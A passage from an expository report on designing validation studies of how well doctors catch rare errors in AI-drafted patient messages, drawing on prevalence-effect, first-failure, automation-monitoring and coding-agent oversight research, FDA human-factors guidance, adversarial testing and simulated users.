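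The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which would have made the prevalence effect look smaller. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) also found a prevalence effect when both conditions were in the laboratory. The size of the effect is less certain, because only one radiologist read each case in the clinic. For 15 misses in 50, the exact 95% interval for the miss rate is 18% to 45%.

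Other studies of radiologists seem to contradict this. Gur and colleagues reported in 2003 that prevalence did not change the area under the ROC curve in a laboratory experiment. This area is the probability that a reader will rate a random case with disease as more suspicious than a random case without it. It does not depend on where readers set their threshold, so it can stay constant while the number of misses rises. Evans and colleagues note that Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a shifted threshold.

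Reed, Ryan and colleagues, in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, tested the effect of expectation alone. They gave 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays and told three groups different things about how many were abnormal. *Radiology*, a Health Imaging news report on research into this question, quotes the conclusion that there was no evidence of an effect on experts' interpretative skills. Being told that disease is rare may influence radiologists much less than spending months hardly ever finding any.

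*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared radiologists' readings of the same mammograms in the clinic and in the laboratory. In the clinic, the radiologists performed significantly better on average and differed less from one another. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, as do a user test and real use. Real patients and familiar routines may improve performance by more than rarity harms it, so a correction for rarity alone could be too large.

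### What this means for reader studies

In a reader study, radiologists interpret a fixed set of images, often once with an AI's help and once without. Researchers usually enrich the set, which means they make disease far more common in it than in a clinic. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the rate for breast screening in North America as three or four cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a set with 50 cancers would need about 14,000 mammograms, and every radiologist would have to read all of them.

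Enrichment also changes how often the AI's mistakes appear. Suppose an AI overlooks 10% of cancers. At 3.5 cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist will encounter an overlooked cancer about once in 2,900 mammograms. In a set that is half cancers, this rises to once in 20. The AI's miss rate is the same, but the radiologist encounters its most dangerous error more than 140 times as often. A report of such a study should therefore give the prevalence of both the disease and each kind of AI error.

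Comparing readings with and without the AI is safer than relying on the miss rate, because both readings use the same enriched set. But the comparison still assumes that rarity affects both equally. A radiologist who almost never finds anything might come to depend more on the AI's marks, which would make the benefit smaller in the clinic than in the laboratory. The area under the ROC curve doesn't help much with this, because it summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a hospital's results depend on the threshold its radiologists use.

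### Experiments that vary how often the AI is wrong

There is less direct evidence about AI errors than about tumours and weapons. Anthis and colleagues set the error rate of a diagram-drawing AI at 10%, 30% or 50%. They measured how much people used the AI after seeing its errors, not how many errors people missed. Even their lowest error rate is 20 times the clinic example's rate of 1 in 200.

The order in which errors appear also seems to matter. TRR 318, a research centre at Paderborn University, describes a study in which an AI's advice became worse and then improved. Participants trusted it less as the errors increased, and their trust did not fully recover after the advice improved. A test team therefore can't assume that a few correct drafts after an error will restore a doctor's earlier trust.

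This affects how to interpret the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Only the first of the 12 wrong suggestions, which came after at least ten correct ones, can have been a complete surprise. The published averages combine it with the 11 later errors, which the radiologists saw after they had a chance to become suspicious. Separate results for the first error would better reflect how radiologists supervise a reliable product.

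### The first failure

People who look for cancer know it exists, even if they seldom see it, but someone supervising a reliable AI may never have seen the AI fail. The first-failure effect is the tendency to respond worst to the first error after a long correct run, before people have seen that an error can happen.

In early experiments on people supervising automated systems, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) compared automation of constant reliability with automation of varying reliability. After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at detecting failures when reliability was constant. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. Validation studies may therefore overestimate how well people detect failures in normal use, because participants usually have nothing to do except use the product.

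*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested people on automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. Participants with a simple task or several complex ones were more likely to detect the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Those with a single complex task did equally well in both periods. People's attention can therefore decline within half an hour, depending on the task.

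*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a test-track experiment in which drivers supervised a car that drove itself reliably behind another vehicle for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then swerved to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag in the lane. Of the 76 drivers who had to act themselves, 21 (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been explicitly trained on what the car could not do, but this did not prevent the crashes. Many who crashed had expected the car to deal with the object.

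In one of these experiments, the car also failed earlier. It drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag. A single warning evidently did not make everyone vigilant, perhaps because a driver can learn little from a lane drift about how the car will handle an obstacle. All the participants were Volvo employees, and some of those who crashed said it was a controlled test and probably not dangerous, so the crash rate could be different for ordinary drivers on a public road.

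### Pooling studies with one surprise each

A pilot can be completely surprised only once in an experiment, so each flight-simulator study of such events produces very little data. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) combined 25 of these studies. The unexpected events included an aircraft on the runway and a warning light on the instrument panel. For each condition, the researchers divided the total number of events that pilots missed by the total number that pilots experienced, so larger studies counted for more. "First failure" in the table means the first or only unexpected event in a study.

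| Where the event was visible | Missed at first failure | Missed at later failures |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| On the cockpit instruments | 41% | 41% |

When events occurred outside the window, pilots missed the first one more than twice as often as later ones. When events appeared on the instruments, the miss rates did not differ, which surprised Wickens and colleagues. They suspect that other differences between the studies in the two columns cancelled out the effect.

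The 50% is probably inflated too. Many of the studies with a first failure outside the window used a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the flight path as a tunnel and tends to keep the pilot looking inside the cockpit. Pilots missed 55% of the first events outside with this display and 33% without it. The 33% may therefore be the fairest figure to compare with the 23% for later events, which would make the first-failure effect about 10 percentage points instead of 27.

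Pooling would suit medical AI, since one manufacturer can rarely recruit enough doctors. If five studies each gave 20 doctors one unexpected error and nobody missed it, the upper bound on the average miss rate would be 3%, compared with 14% for each study alone. But an average can hide one bad product. If doctors miss 15% of errors with one product and none with the other four, the pooled rate will be about 3%, and every miss will come from the same study. The studies also need similar errors, similar runs of correct output and the same definition of a miss. Wickens and colleagues wanted to add real accident reports, but in nearly all of them the pilots had eventually noticed the event, and it was hard to tell when. Patient messages have a natural deadline, because the doctor either sends the wrong draft or doesn't.

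### Giving each participant one surprise

For a product that seldom errs, the most realistic test a small team can run gives each participant a single unexpected error. A doctor might review 30 drafts in a session, with the only error in the 25th. The team scores how the doctor handles that draft and uses the others to build the doctor's trust in the product.

If 36 doctors take part and all catch the error, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/36), or 8%. If one misses it, the bound rises to 12.5%. The design would probably reveal a moderately common problem, since the chance of seeing at least one miss is 84% when the true miss rate is 5%. When the true miss rate is 2%, the chance is only 52%.

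The experiments with automation and drivers suggest at least 20 or 30 error-free minutes before the planned error. They also suggest giving participants other work, such as answering phone calls or finding test results, because people who only monitor may do unusually well. An unplanned error in the tenth draft would make the planned error in the 25th less surprising.

The introduction to the session can also lead participants to expect an error. Victor and colleagues told drivers that the study was about their experience of autonomous driving. They disclosed the full purpose afterwards and asked participants not to tell colleagues until later. A hospital could do something similar, with approval from an ethics committee. If one doctor tells the others that there is a mistake near the end, the remaining sessions will measure how well doctors catch a mistake they expect.

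Training can also make people less likely to miss rare errors. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. They kept cancerous cells at 20% of the images that needed labels, but varied the share among separate practice images that came with feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when they made up 50% of the practice images than when they made up 20%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and that only one, a burst of frequent targets with feedback, helped people find rare targets, though it also increased false alarms. If a team starts its validation study with a practice block full of AI errors, it may partly remove the weakness it wants to measure. This is fine if every customer will get the same training equally often.

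After the surprise, the session can continue with more errors. These can show which kinds of error doctors can't recognise even when they are suspicious. Researchers need to report these results separately, because the doctors now know that the AI makes mistakes.

### Testing several error rates

A team could instead test groups of doctors at different error rates and extend the trend to the rate in the clinic. The usual approach is to fit a straight line relating the log odds of missing an error to the log odds of an error occurring. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not.

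Suppose doctors miss 20% of errors when half of the drafts are wrong and 30% when a tenth are wrong. Extending the line to 1 wrong draft in 200 gives a miss rate of about 48%. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30%, the team would need roughly 290 independent reviews of wrong drafts in each group. In the group where a tenth of the drafts are wrong, that means reviewing 2,900 drafts. With 20 doctors per group, the estimated slope would be little better than a guess.

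The line also may not stay straight. Wickens and colleagues suggest that a first failure may differ in kind from an event that people merely consider unlikely. No group that meets several errors per session can show what happens at the first one. Each doctor should work at only one error rate, because distrust built up at a high rate may carry over to a lower one.

### Adjusting the miss rate

If the team already has results from a test with frequent errors, it can adjust them. Let m be the miss rate in the test and k the factor by which rarity multiplies the odds of a miss:

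miss rate at work = k × m / (1 − m + k × m)

If the miss rate in the test is 40%, the odds of a miss are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If rarity doubles those odds, they become 1.33, which corresponds to a miss rate of 1.33/2.33, or 57%. The correction multiplies the odds rather than the miss rate because doubling a miss rate above 50% would give more than 100%.

| Miss rate in the test | If rarity doubles the odds | If rarity triples the odds |
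|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 10% | 18% | 25% |
| 40% | 57% | 67% |
| 67% | 80% | 86% |

The bottom row is close to the result of the patient-message study, in which physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors. Their oversight was so poor that the adjustment makes little practical difference, but the adjustment matters more for a product that appears to pass.

Epping and colleagues applied a related correction, also a straight line on the log-odds scale, to people's estimates of the probability that a cell was cancerous. It substantially reduced the errors in those estimates. But they could fit the line to cases with known answers from the same platform, whereas a team testing a new product has no results from the clinic to fit it to.

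The best available value of k may have to come from another field. In the mammography study by Evans and colleagues, the miss rate was 30% in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory, which gives a k of (0.30/0.70)/(0.12/0.88), or about 3.1. This value includes the effect of every difference between the two settings. Even if the 12% were exact, the uncertainty in the 30% alone means k could be anywhere from 1.6 to 5.9, so a miss rate of 40% in the test could mean anything from 52% to 80% at work. Gur and colleagues found that radiologists did better in the clinic, so k could also be below 1. It seems best to publish the unadjusted rate next to the results for several values of k, and to choose those values before the test.

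An upper bound needs the same adjustment. If a test with frequent errors gives a bound of 8%, it becomes 15% when rarity doubles the odds of a miss and 21% with the mammography figure. A bound from the 36 doctors who each met one surprise error would need no adjustment for rarity, provided the preceding correct drafts had led them to stop expecting an error.

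## Reading close calls, checking behaviour and interviews

A small study can reveal a danger before anyone makes the mistake, because people often hesitate, backtrack or complain at the point where someone will later go wrong. This works well for confusing controls but less well for AI errors, because a doctor who misses an error in an AI's draft usually has no trouble with the draft and nothing to complain about. In a recent experiment, people supervising a coding agent failed to fix 61% of its hidden defects, and most of the time they were confident that the code was right.

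### Looking for causes instead of frequencies

The bounds and corrections in the preceding sections treat a study as a way to measure a rate. The FDA, however, asks for a qualitative analysis of which part of the interface caused each error, so that designers can change it. The best defence of small studies is that one participant who makes an error because of a lasting flaw, such as the hidden stop button, gives the manufacturer enough information to fix it, whatever share of users it affects.

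Before the test, the team defines what counts as success on each critical task. Observers then watch without helping and record use errors, close calls (in which the user gets into difficulty but recovers before harm occurs), repeated attempts and apparent confusion. After the last scenario, an interviewer asks every participant open, neutral questions, first about the device in general, then about each critical task, and then about each problem the observers saw. The team uses the observations and answers to explain each problem. If the team changes the design, it tests the changed parts again.

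The FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical infusion device. Three participants started to purge the tubing (flush it with fluid) before disconnecting the line from the patient. The observers saw the error but could not explain it. In the interviews, all three said the purge options on the screen had confused them. Two other participants made no error but reported the same confusion. The manufacturer redesigned the screen, and in the retest nobody made the error or found the screen confusing.

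With the two extra reports, the method can find more than the sample size suggests. Suppose a screen leads 2% of users into a harmful error but makes 20% hesitate or complain. With 15 participants, the FDA's general minimum, there is a 26% chance of seeing the harmful error and a 96% chance of seeing at least one participant hesitate or complain.

### Errors that the reviewer does not notice

The FDA acknowledges that a participant may make several errors, notice none of them and have no complaints. With a physical device, an observer can often still see the mistakes. But a doctor who sends a wrong draft may look the same as one who sends a correct draft, with no hesitation for the observer to record.

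The interviewer should also start by asking what the doctor remembers of the patient's symptoms, the draft's advice and anything they looked up, because asking "How did that happen?" reveals that there was an error. The interviewer can then show the error and ask whether the doctor noticed it. Later answers are less reliable, because a missing instruction looks obvious once someone has pointed it out.

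The team should decide before the first session that a miss still counts if the doctor explains it by saying "I assumed you had checked the drafts". The doctor may well make the same assumption about the hospital's software at work. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples would set a bad precedent here, because its reasoning could excuse the doctor's miss. In the example, a participant does not check the expiry date on a component because they do not expect a test to include expired parts. The FDA's sample analysis classes this as a "test artifact", an error caused by conditions unlike real use, and concludes that the product needs no redesign. The FDA also warns that a study with many such explanations may need repeating under more realistic conditions.

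The failure rate can also matter even when the cause is known. In another FDA example, people testing a blood glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They have read the warning but say "that's just not how I do it". The FDA considers the remaining risk acceptable because a redesign would probably not change the habit and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk of infection. This seems right for a rare infection from a finger prick. But when tired doctors skim drafts, it is hard to weigh the benefits against the risk without at least a rough idea of how many errors get through.

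### People who were sure the code was right

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people supervise AI agents. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight students and four professionals, about times when they had accepted its output without much checking. Some had done this deliberately, because the task was unimportant or the AI had been reliable so far. Others realized only afterwards that they had done it. One said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Another started checking again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. The interviewees described many outward signs of weak checking, including short prompts, skimming and watching videos while the agent worked. None of these signs was dependable. For example, a short prompt can also come from someone who knows exactly what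 to ask for.

In the main experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect that did not show up in the automatic checks participants had to run before submitting their work. In the remaining two, the code failed those checks and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. In one of the tasks with a silent defect, the code that added up members' charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

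Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Fix rates varied even more between defects. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check, such as rereading the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

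Participants' own ratings were a poor guide to how effective their oversight was. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where a defect went unfixed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, but only for comparing the same person's work across tasks. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the five-point scale for the one they fixed. People who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than people who gave themselves low ones.

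Behavioural oversight was often plentiful and ineffective. The researchers traced what participants did on each task, which gives the following breakdown of the 43 failures:

| Where the checking broke down | Defects not fixed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
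| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 failures, participants had done more checking than the study required. Some had asked the agent to check its own work. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed the refund error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the total should be zero.

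The table is also a good argument for the FDA's approach. It shows designers that another reminder to check would probably achieve little, while a list of untested requirements might achieve more. But the researchers could produce the table only because they had planted the defects and knew what evidence would expose each one. Tracing causes therefore works for oversight failures too, but only if some occur during the study.

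### After a visible failure

Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. The share of tasks with any extra checking barely changed (92% before, 91% after), but the share in which participants produced evidence of the defect rose from 42% to 57%. Counting checks alone would have missed this improvement. The first-half results are probably the better guide to ordinary work, where people don't get this feedback.

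A visible failure seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and its exact 95% interval runs from about 0% to 41% even if the 11 results are independent, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

An older experiment found a longer-lasting effect. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The aid gave some of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. Over the next two hours, these students looked up 97.4% of the readings needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen the aid fail. The difference persisted even as the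 first group's trust in the aid slowly recovered.

But the extra checking may not have protected them. After 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave another wrong one, and 2 of the 22 students with the early warning accepted it, compared with 3 of the 22 without. The warning made a clearer difference when the wrong diagnosis came after only five correct ones. None of 22 students with the warning accepted it, compared with 6 of 22 without. Since nobody knows how long an obvious error affects later checking, a test team should report where in the session each one appeared.

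### Signs worth recording

For each seeded error, the team can list in advance the evidence that would expose it, such as the medication list in the patient's chart, and log whether the doctor opened that evidence before sending the reply. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) tested this with 120 medical students, who prescribed drugs for invented patients. Each case included one drug that the patient should not have had, and the students could look up every drug in a built-in reference. When the warning software failed to flag the dangerous drug, students who did not open its reference page were significantly more likely to prescribe it. Faulty warning software also made students less likely to open that page than having no warning software.

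However, 46% of the students with faulty software missed the error despite opening the page. Manzey and colleagues found the same in an earlier experiment with 42 students who had a diagnostic aid. Eighteen of them accepted its first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading needed to reject it. A log can show that a doctor opened the chart, but not whether they took in its contents.

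The source also has to be independent of the AI. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people who search for information with a chatbot, participants with high trust in the chatbot used the chatbot itself for verification. Asking the AI "Are you sure?" should therefore not count as opening the evidence. The study also reports that overreliance could persist even when people actively consulted other sources.

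In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Five students had opened all the necessary readings and still accepted the diagnosis, and four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of those four said that a nitrogen flow was normal when it had been much too low. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked. Recall questions are easy to add to an interview. If each doctor gets one surprise error, the interviewer can ask these questions right after the draft that contains it, without affecting any result that matters.

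**Time spent.** Participants in the coding experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent defects they recognised and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the difference is presumably time spent repairing defects after finding them, so it overstates how much longer people looked. Comparing times across different errors is also misleading. Participants spent 8.7 minutes on the timetable task, where only one of 12 succeeded, and 6.1 minutes on the refund task, where nine did. A team should compare times only for the same draft, or with the same doctor's usual pace.

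Time spent per reading did not identify the vulnerable students in advance either. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who later accepted the wrong diagnosis had spent as long on each reading as the others while the aid was working properly. The students who rejected the wrong diagnosis slowed down only when it appeared. The FDA also advises against timing tasks in a validation study unless the team has defined them in advance as time-critical. It is therefore better to measure reading times in earlier design tests or a separate experiment.

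**Changes over the session.** If a doctor opens the chart for each of the first ten drafts and for none of the last ten, that is a warning sign, even if none of the drafts was wrong. But fewer clicks can also mean that the doctor has learned where to look. The students with a diagnostic aid gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary, but still opened about 93% of the ones they needed. The log should therefore record checks of decisive evidence separately from other checks.

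Slower changes will not appear in a test. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who constantly approve an agent's requests stop paying attention to them. If they are right, new users in a two-hour session will check unusually well.

A doctor might edit a wrong draft, move the cursor to "send" and only then notice that the message should tell the dizzy patient to call. If the team counts only misses, this close call will be recorded as a success, so the team should also note when the doctor noticed the error and what prompted it. A prompt in the product, such as a summary of the patient's symptoms beside the button, may work again, but another doctor may not happen to glance back at the message.

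Eye trackers and heart monitors seem to be a poor use of a small budget. In the coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found no reliable difference in heart or breathing measures between defects people fixed and defects they missed. The link between the rate of eye fixations and whether people fixed a defect reversed when they compared each person with themselves.

### When a sign can replace failures

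Signs such as an unopened chart are more common than failures, so a team can count more of them. But the team can use them to learn about the miss rate only if data from outside the current study shows that they are linked to misses.

The coding experiment shows how much the choice of sign matters. These counts follow from the breakdown of the checking:

| What the participant did | Tasks | Defects not fixed |
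|---|---|---|
| Any extra check | 65 | 37 (57%) |
| No extra check | 6 | 6 (100%) |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 9 (26%) |
| Did not produce such evidence | 36 | 34 (94%) |

The absence of any extra check would have flagged only 6 of the 43 failures. The absence of relevant evidence would have flagged 34. With a link this strong, a team could estimate the miss rate from the sign. Let s be the share of reviews in which the person produces the evidence:

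miss rate = s × 26% + (1 − s) × 94%

In the experiment, s was 49%, for which the formula gives the observed miss rate of 61%. If a new interface raised s to 80%, the formula would predict a miss rate of about 39%.

That prediction could easily be wrong, because it assumes that people directed to the evidence by the interface will understand it as well as people who looked for it themselves. Suppose a new version of the message tool automatically opens the chart beside every draft. The log would then record that every doctor opened the chart, even if the doctors read it no more than before. The browser-agent study described earlier had a related problem. Its new interface helped people find errors faster, but they accepted just as many wrong answers.

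A sign can reasonably stand in for failures if a separate experiment with seeded errors has linked it to failures for the same kinds of error, and if the link held when the interface changed. Such an experiment is feasible, but distinguishing a miss rate of 20% from one of 40% takes about 82 independent reviews per group, as in the earlier comparison of two interfaces. Here too, repeated reviews by one doctor add less information than reviews by different doctors. In the prescribing experiment, the intraclass correlation for the share of time spent reading drug references was 0.23. Without evidence of this kind, designers can still use a sign to decide what to fix, but it can't support a claim about the miss rate.

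### Near misses with different causes

A more basic objection to relying on close calls is that near misses and serious failures can have different causes. In the infusion example, the interviews traced the errors and the complaints to the same screen, so fixing the screen dealt with both. With AI errors, close calls and serious failures may not share a cause in this way. A close call requires the doctor to notice something, so close calls will mostly involve errors that are fairly easy to notice.

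Suppose several doctors almost send drafts with misspelt drug names but correct them in time. The team adds a spell-checker, and the close calls stop. Doctors still send the draft that leaves out the instruction to call the clinic as readily as before, because nothing about it makes them hesitate. The drop in close calls makes the product look much safer, although the dangerous error is exactly as likely to reach a patient.

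People can miss the same error for different reasons. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis in the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them without taking them in, and one remembered the contradictory readings correctly but followed the aid anyway. A redesign that made everyone open every reading would have addressed at most six of the 11 cases.

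A close call is good evidence of a hazard, and the team should act on it even if nobody has come to harm, but a session without close calls is weak evidence of safety because people who don't notice a problem also show no difficulty. Before a team relies on close calls to track a serious failure, it should provoke that failure with seeded errors and check in the interviews that the close calls and the failure have the same cause.

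## Searching for failures with adversarial testers and simulated users

A team can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to turn up in its sample. Adversarial testers are people who look for conditions in which reviewers miss errors. Simulated users are computer models that stand in for human participants, so a team can try thousands of conditions cheaply. Adversarial testers are good at finding hazards, but their results barely narrow the estimate of the overall miss rate, because they choose difficult conditions rather than typical ones. Simulated users can suggest where to look, but in recent comparisons they made fewer mistakes than real people, and different ones.

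If one doctor sends the wrong steroid advice during a search, the team knows that this failure can happen. To learn how often it happens, the team needs to know how common the tested conditions are and how doctors do under all other conditions. *Reality Check* (2025), a proposal for evaluating AI's real-world effects, similarly separates red teaming from field testing. Red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail, finds the conditions under which it breaks down, and field testing can then determine whether those breakdowns occur in regular use. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that searching for an AI's failures can turn up some too rare ever to occur in practice and can overlook others by looking in the wrong place. The same seems true of searching for human misses.

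### How adversarial testers work

The reviewers in such a test are honest people doing their best, and the errors are ordinary ones that the AI could make. The tester changes the circumstances. For the tool that drafts patient messages, these might be:

| What the tester varies | Easier setting | Harder setting |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 5 messages waiting | 40 messages waiting |
| Fatigue | Start of a day shift | End of a night shift |
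| Time pressure | No limit | Next patient in ten minutes |
| Interface state | Chart open beside the draft | Draft on a phone, chart out of sight |
| Plausibility of the error | Draft contradicts itself | Fluent draft omits one instruction |

Experiments can suggest further conditions to test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. A tester could therefore vary how many clicks it takes to fix a draft. Doctors who use the product every day may know of conditions that the design team does not, such as approving drafts from a notification without opening the message.

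Five factors with two settings each give 32 combinations, and testing three doctors in each would take 96 doctors. The tester can use fewer doctors by starting with the combination that looks worst and easing one factor at a time. If doctors still miss the error with only five messages waiting, workload is probably not the main cause. The tester drops combinations in which everyone catches the error and keeps the ones that look dangerous.

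The team then has to retest the combinations that looked dangerous on new participants, because the earlier ones now know about the error and because some combinations will look dangerous by chance. Suppose doctors miss 10% of errors in all 32 combinations, so that none of the factors matters. With three doctors per combination, there is still about a 60% chance that at least two of the three miss the error in at least one combination. A tester would then report a miss rate of 67% or more for a combination whose true rate is 10%.

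The test conditions also have to occur in real work. Anyone given five seconds per draft will miss errors, so a failure found that way is of little use unless some clinic works at that pace. For fatigue, recruiting doctors who have just finished a night shift is more realistic than asking rested doctors to act tired.

Such a search is most useful when misses cluster in conditions that an ordinary sample would probably not include.

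### Weighting a hazard by how often it occurs

Suppose the tester suspects that doctors review drafts poorly on a phone at the end of a night shift. The team tests fresh participants, and 12 of 30 doctors miss the error in this condition, compared with 1 of 30 in ordinary conditions. If the condition made no difference, a gap this wide would appear only about once in 1,000 such studies, so the team has found a real hazard.

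The hospital's logs show that the harsh condition makes up 1% of the work. To get the overall miss rate, the team weights each condition by its share:

0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 3.3% = 3.7%

| | Share of work | Doctors who missed the error | 95% interval | Adds to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh condition | 1% | 12 of 30 | 23% to 59% | 0.4 points |
| Ordinary conditions | 99% | 1 of 30 | 0.1% to 17% | 3.3 points |

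The ordinary conditions account for nearly all of the 3.7% and nearly all of its uncertainty. Even if the team knew the exact miss rate in the harsh condition, the overall rate could still be anywhere from about 0.5% to 17%. Testing all 60 doctors in ordinary conditions would have estimated the overall rate better. Two misses among them would have given an interval of 0.4% to 11.5%, but the team would not have found the hazard.

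For a hospital group that reviews 1,000 drafts a day, 1 in 200 of which contains an error, these figures imply about seven failures a year in the harsh condition and 60 in ordinary ones. The number in ordinary conditions could be anywhere from two to 310. Fixing the harsh condition would still make sense, because blocking approvals from phones takes little work and would prevent several failures a year. But the team should not claim that this makes the product safe overall.

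The result depends heavily on the weight given to the harsh condition. If that condition made up 20% of the work, the overall miss rate would be about 11%, and three-quarters of the misses would come from it. The two conditions contribute equally to the misses when the harsh one makes up about 8% of the work.

Strictly, the weight should be the condition's share of the AI's errors, not its share of the work. If patients who write at night have more complicated problems and the AI makes errors four times as often on their messages, the harsh condition's share of errors is about 4%, and the overall miss rate rises to 4.8%. "Ordinary" here covers everything the tester did not single out, which may include other harsh conditions.

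### A cognitive model of a distracted driver

Researchers build simulated users in two main ways. Some write cognitive models, which are programs with human-like limits on attention, memory and perception. Others give a language model a role to play. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) notes that several studies found mismatches between language models and real users. The paper combines reinforcement learning with training on human data to make its simulated users behave more like people.

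Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025), in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, built a cognitive model of drivers who divide their attention between the road and a touchscreen. In some runs the car has lane-centring assistance, which steers it towards the middle of the lane, so the driver is partly supervising a machine. The simulation works as follows:

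1. One program learns to drive by trial and error. It loses points when the car leaves the road or strays too far from the speed limit. During training, the researchers cut off its view at random for 0.2 to 5 seconds, so its forecast of future points gets worse the longer it has not seen the road.
2. Another program learns to find items on the touchscreen quickly, with realistic eye movements and a short-term memory.
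3. A third program, the supervisor, receives only the forecasts of the other two and learns when to move the driver's gaze so as to lose the fewest points overall.
4. The researchers run all three together and record how long the simulated driver looks at the screen.

With lane-centring on, the driving forecast falls more slowly while the driver looks away, so the driver glances at the screen for longer. The longer glances come from what the programs learned, not from a rule that the driver should trust the assistance.

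Jokinen and colleagues adjusted the model's noise settings to fit a driving-simulator experiment. With those settings unchanged, they compared the model with 27,676 sequences of touchscreen use, typically of about five interactions each, recorded in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles. The model correctly predicted that glances get shorter at higher speeds and longer with lane-centring, and it accounted for 97% of the variation in average glance length across speeds and levels of assistance. But it slightly overestimated glance length with assistance and underestimated it without, so it exaggerated the effect of automation.

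This is a strong test because the researchers had not tuned the model to the real driving data. But the model predicts where drivers look. In the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, 21 drivers crashed while looking straight at the obstacle, and even a perfect model of glances would not have predicted those crashes.

Other cognitive models come closer to predicting misses. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* attributes the decline in detected targets during a task to a growing reluctance to report a target, lapses of attention and a change in how people guess. Gunzelmann, Byrne and colleagues, in *Using Computational Cognitive Modeling to Predict Dual-Task Performance With Sleep Deprivation*, represented fatigue as very brief interruptions in mental processing. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) fitted a model to the decisions of people who predicted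 diabetes with an AI's help, and the model predicted those decisions better than rival models did. A simulation of a tired doctor checking AI drafts would need all of these elements, fitted to data from doctors.

### A language model in the role of a user

*Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) used language models to test two phone apps, one for learning languages and one for booking trips. The researchers supplied a task, a starting screen and a database of all the app's screens and the links between them. One copy of the language model, the facilitator, presented the task and the screen. Another, the evaluator, listed the plausible next steps, rated how likely each was to help, chose one and explained why. The facilitator then fetched the next screen, and the process repeated until the evaluator finished the task or got stuck in a loop more than five times.

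The researchers ran this system 16 times, using GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave the same tasks to ten people:

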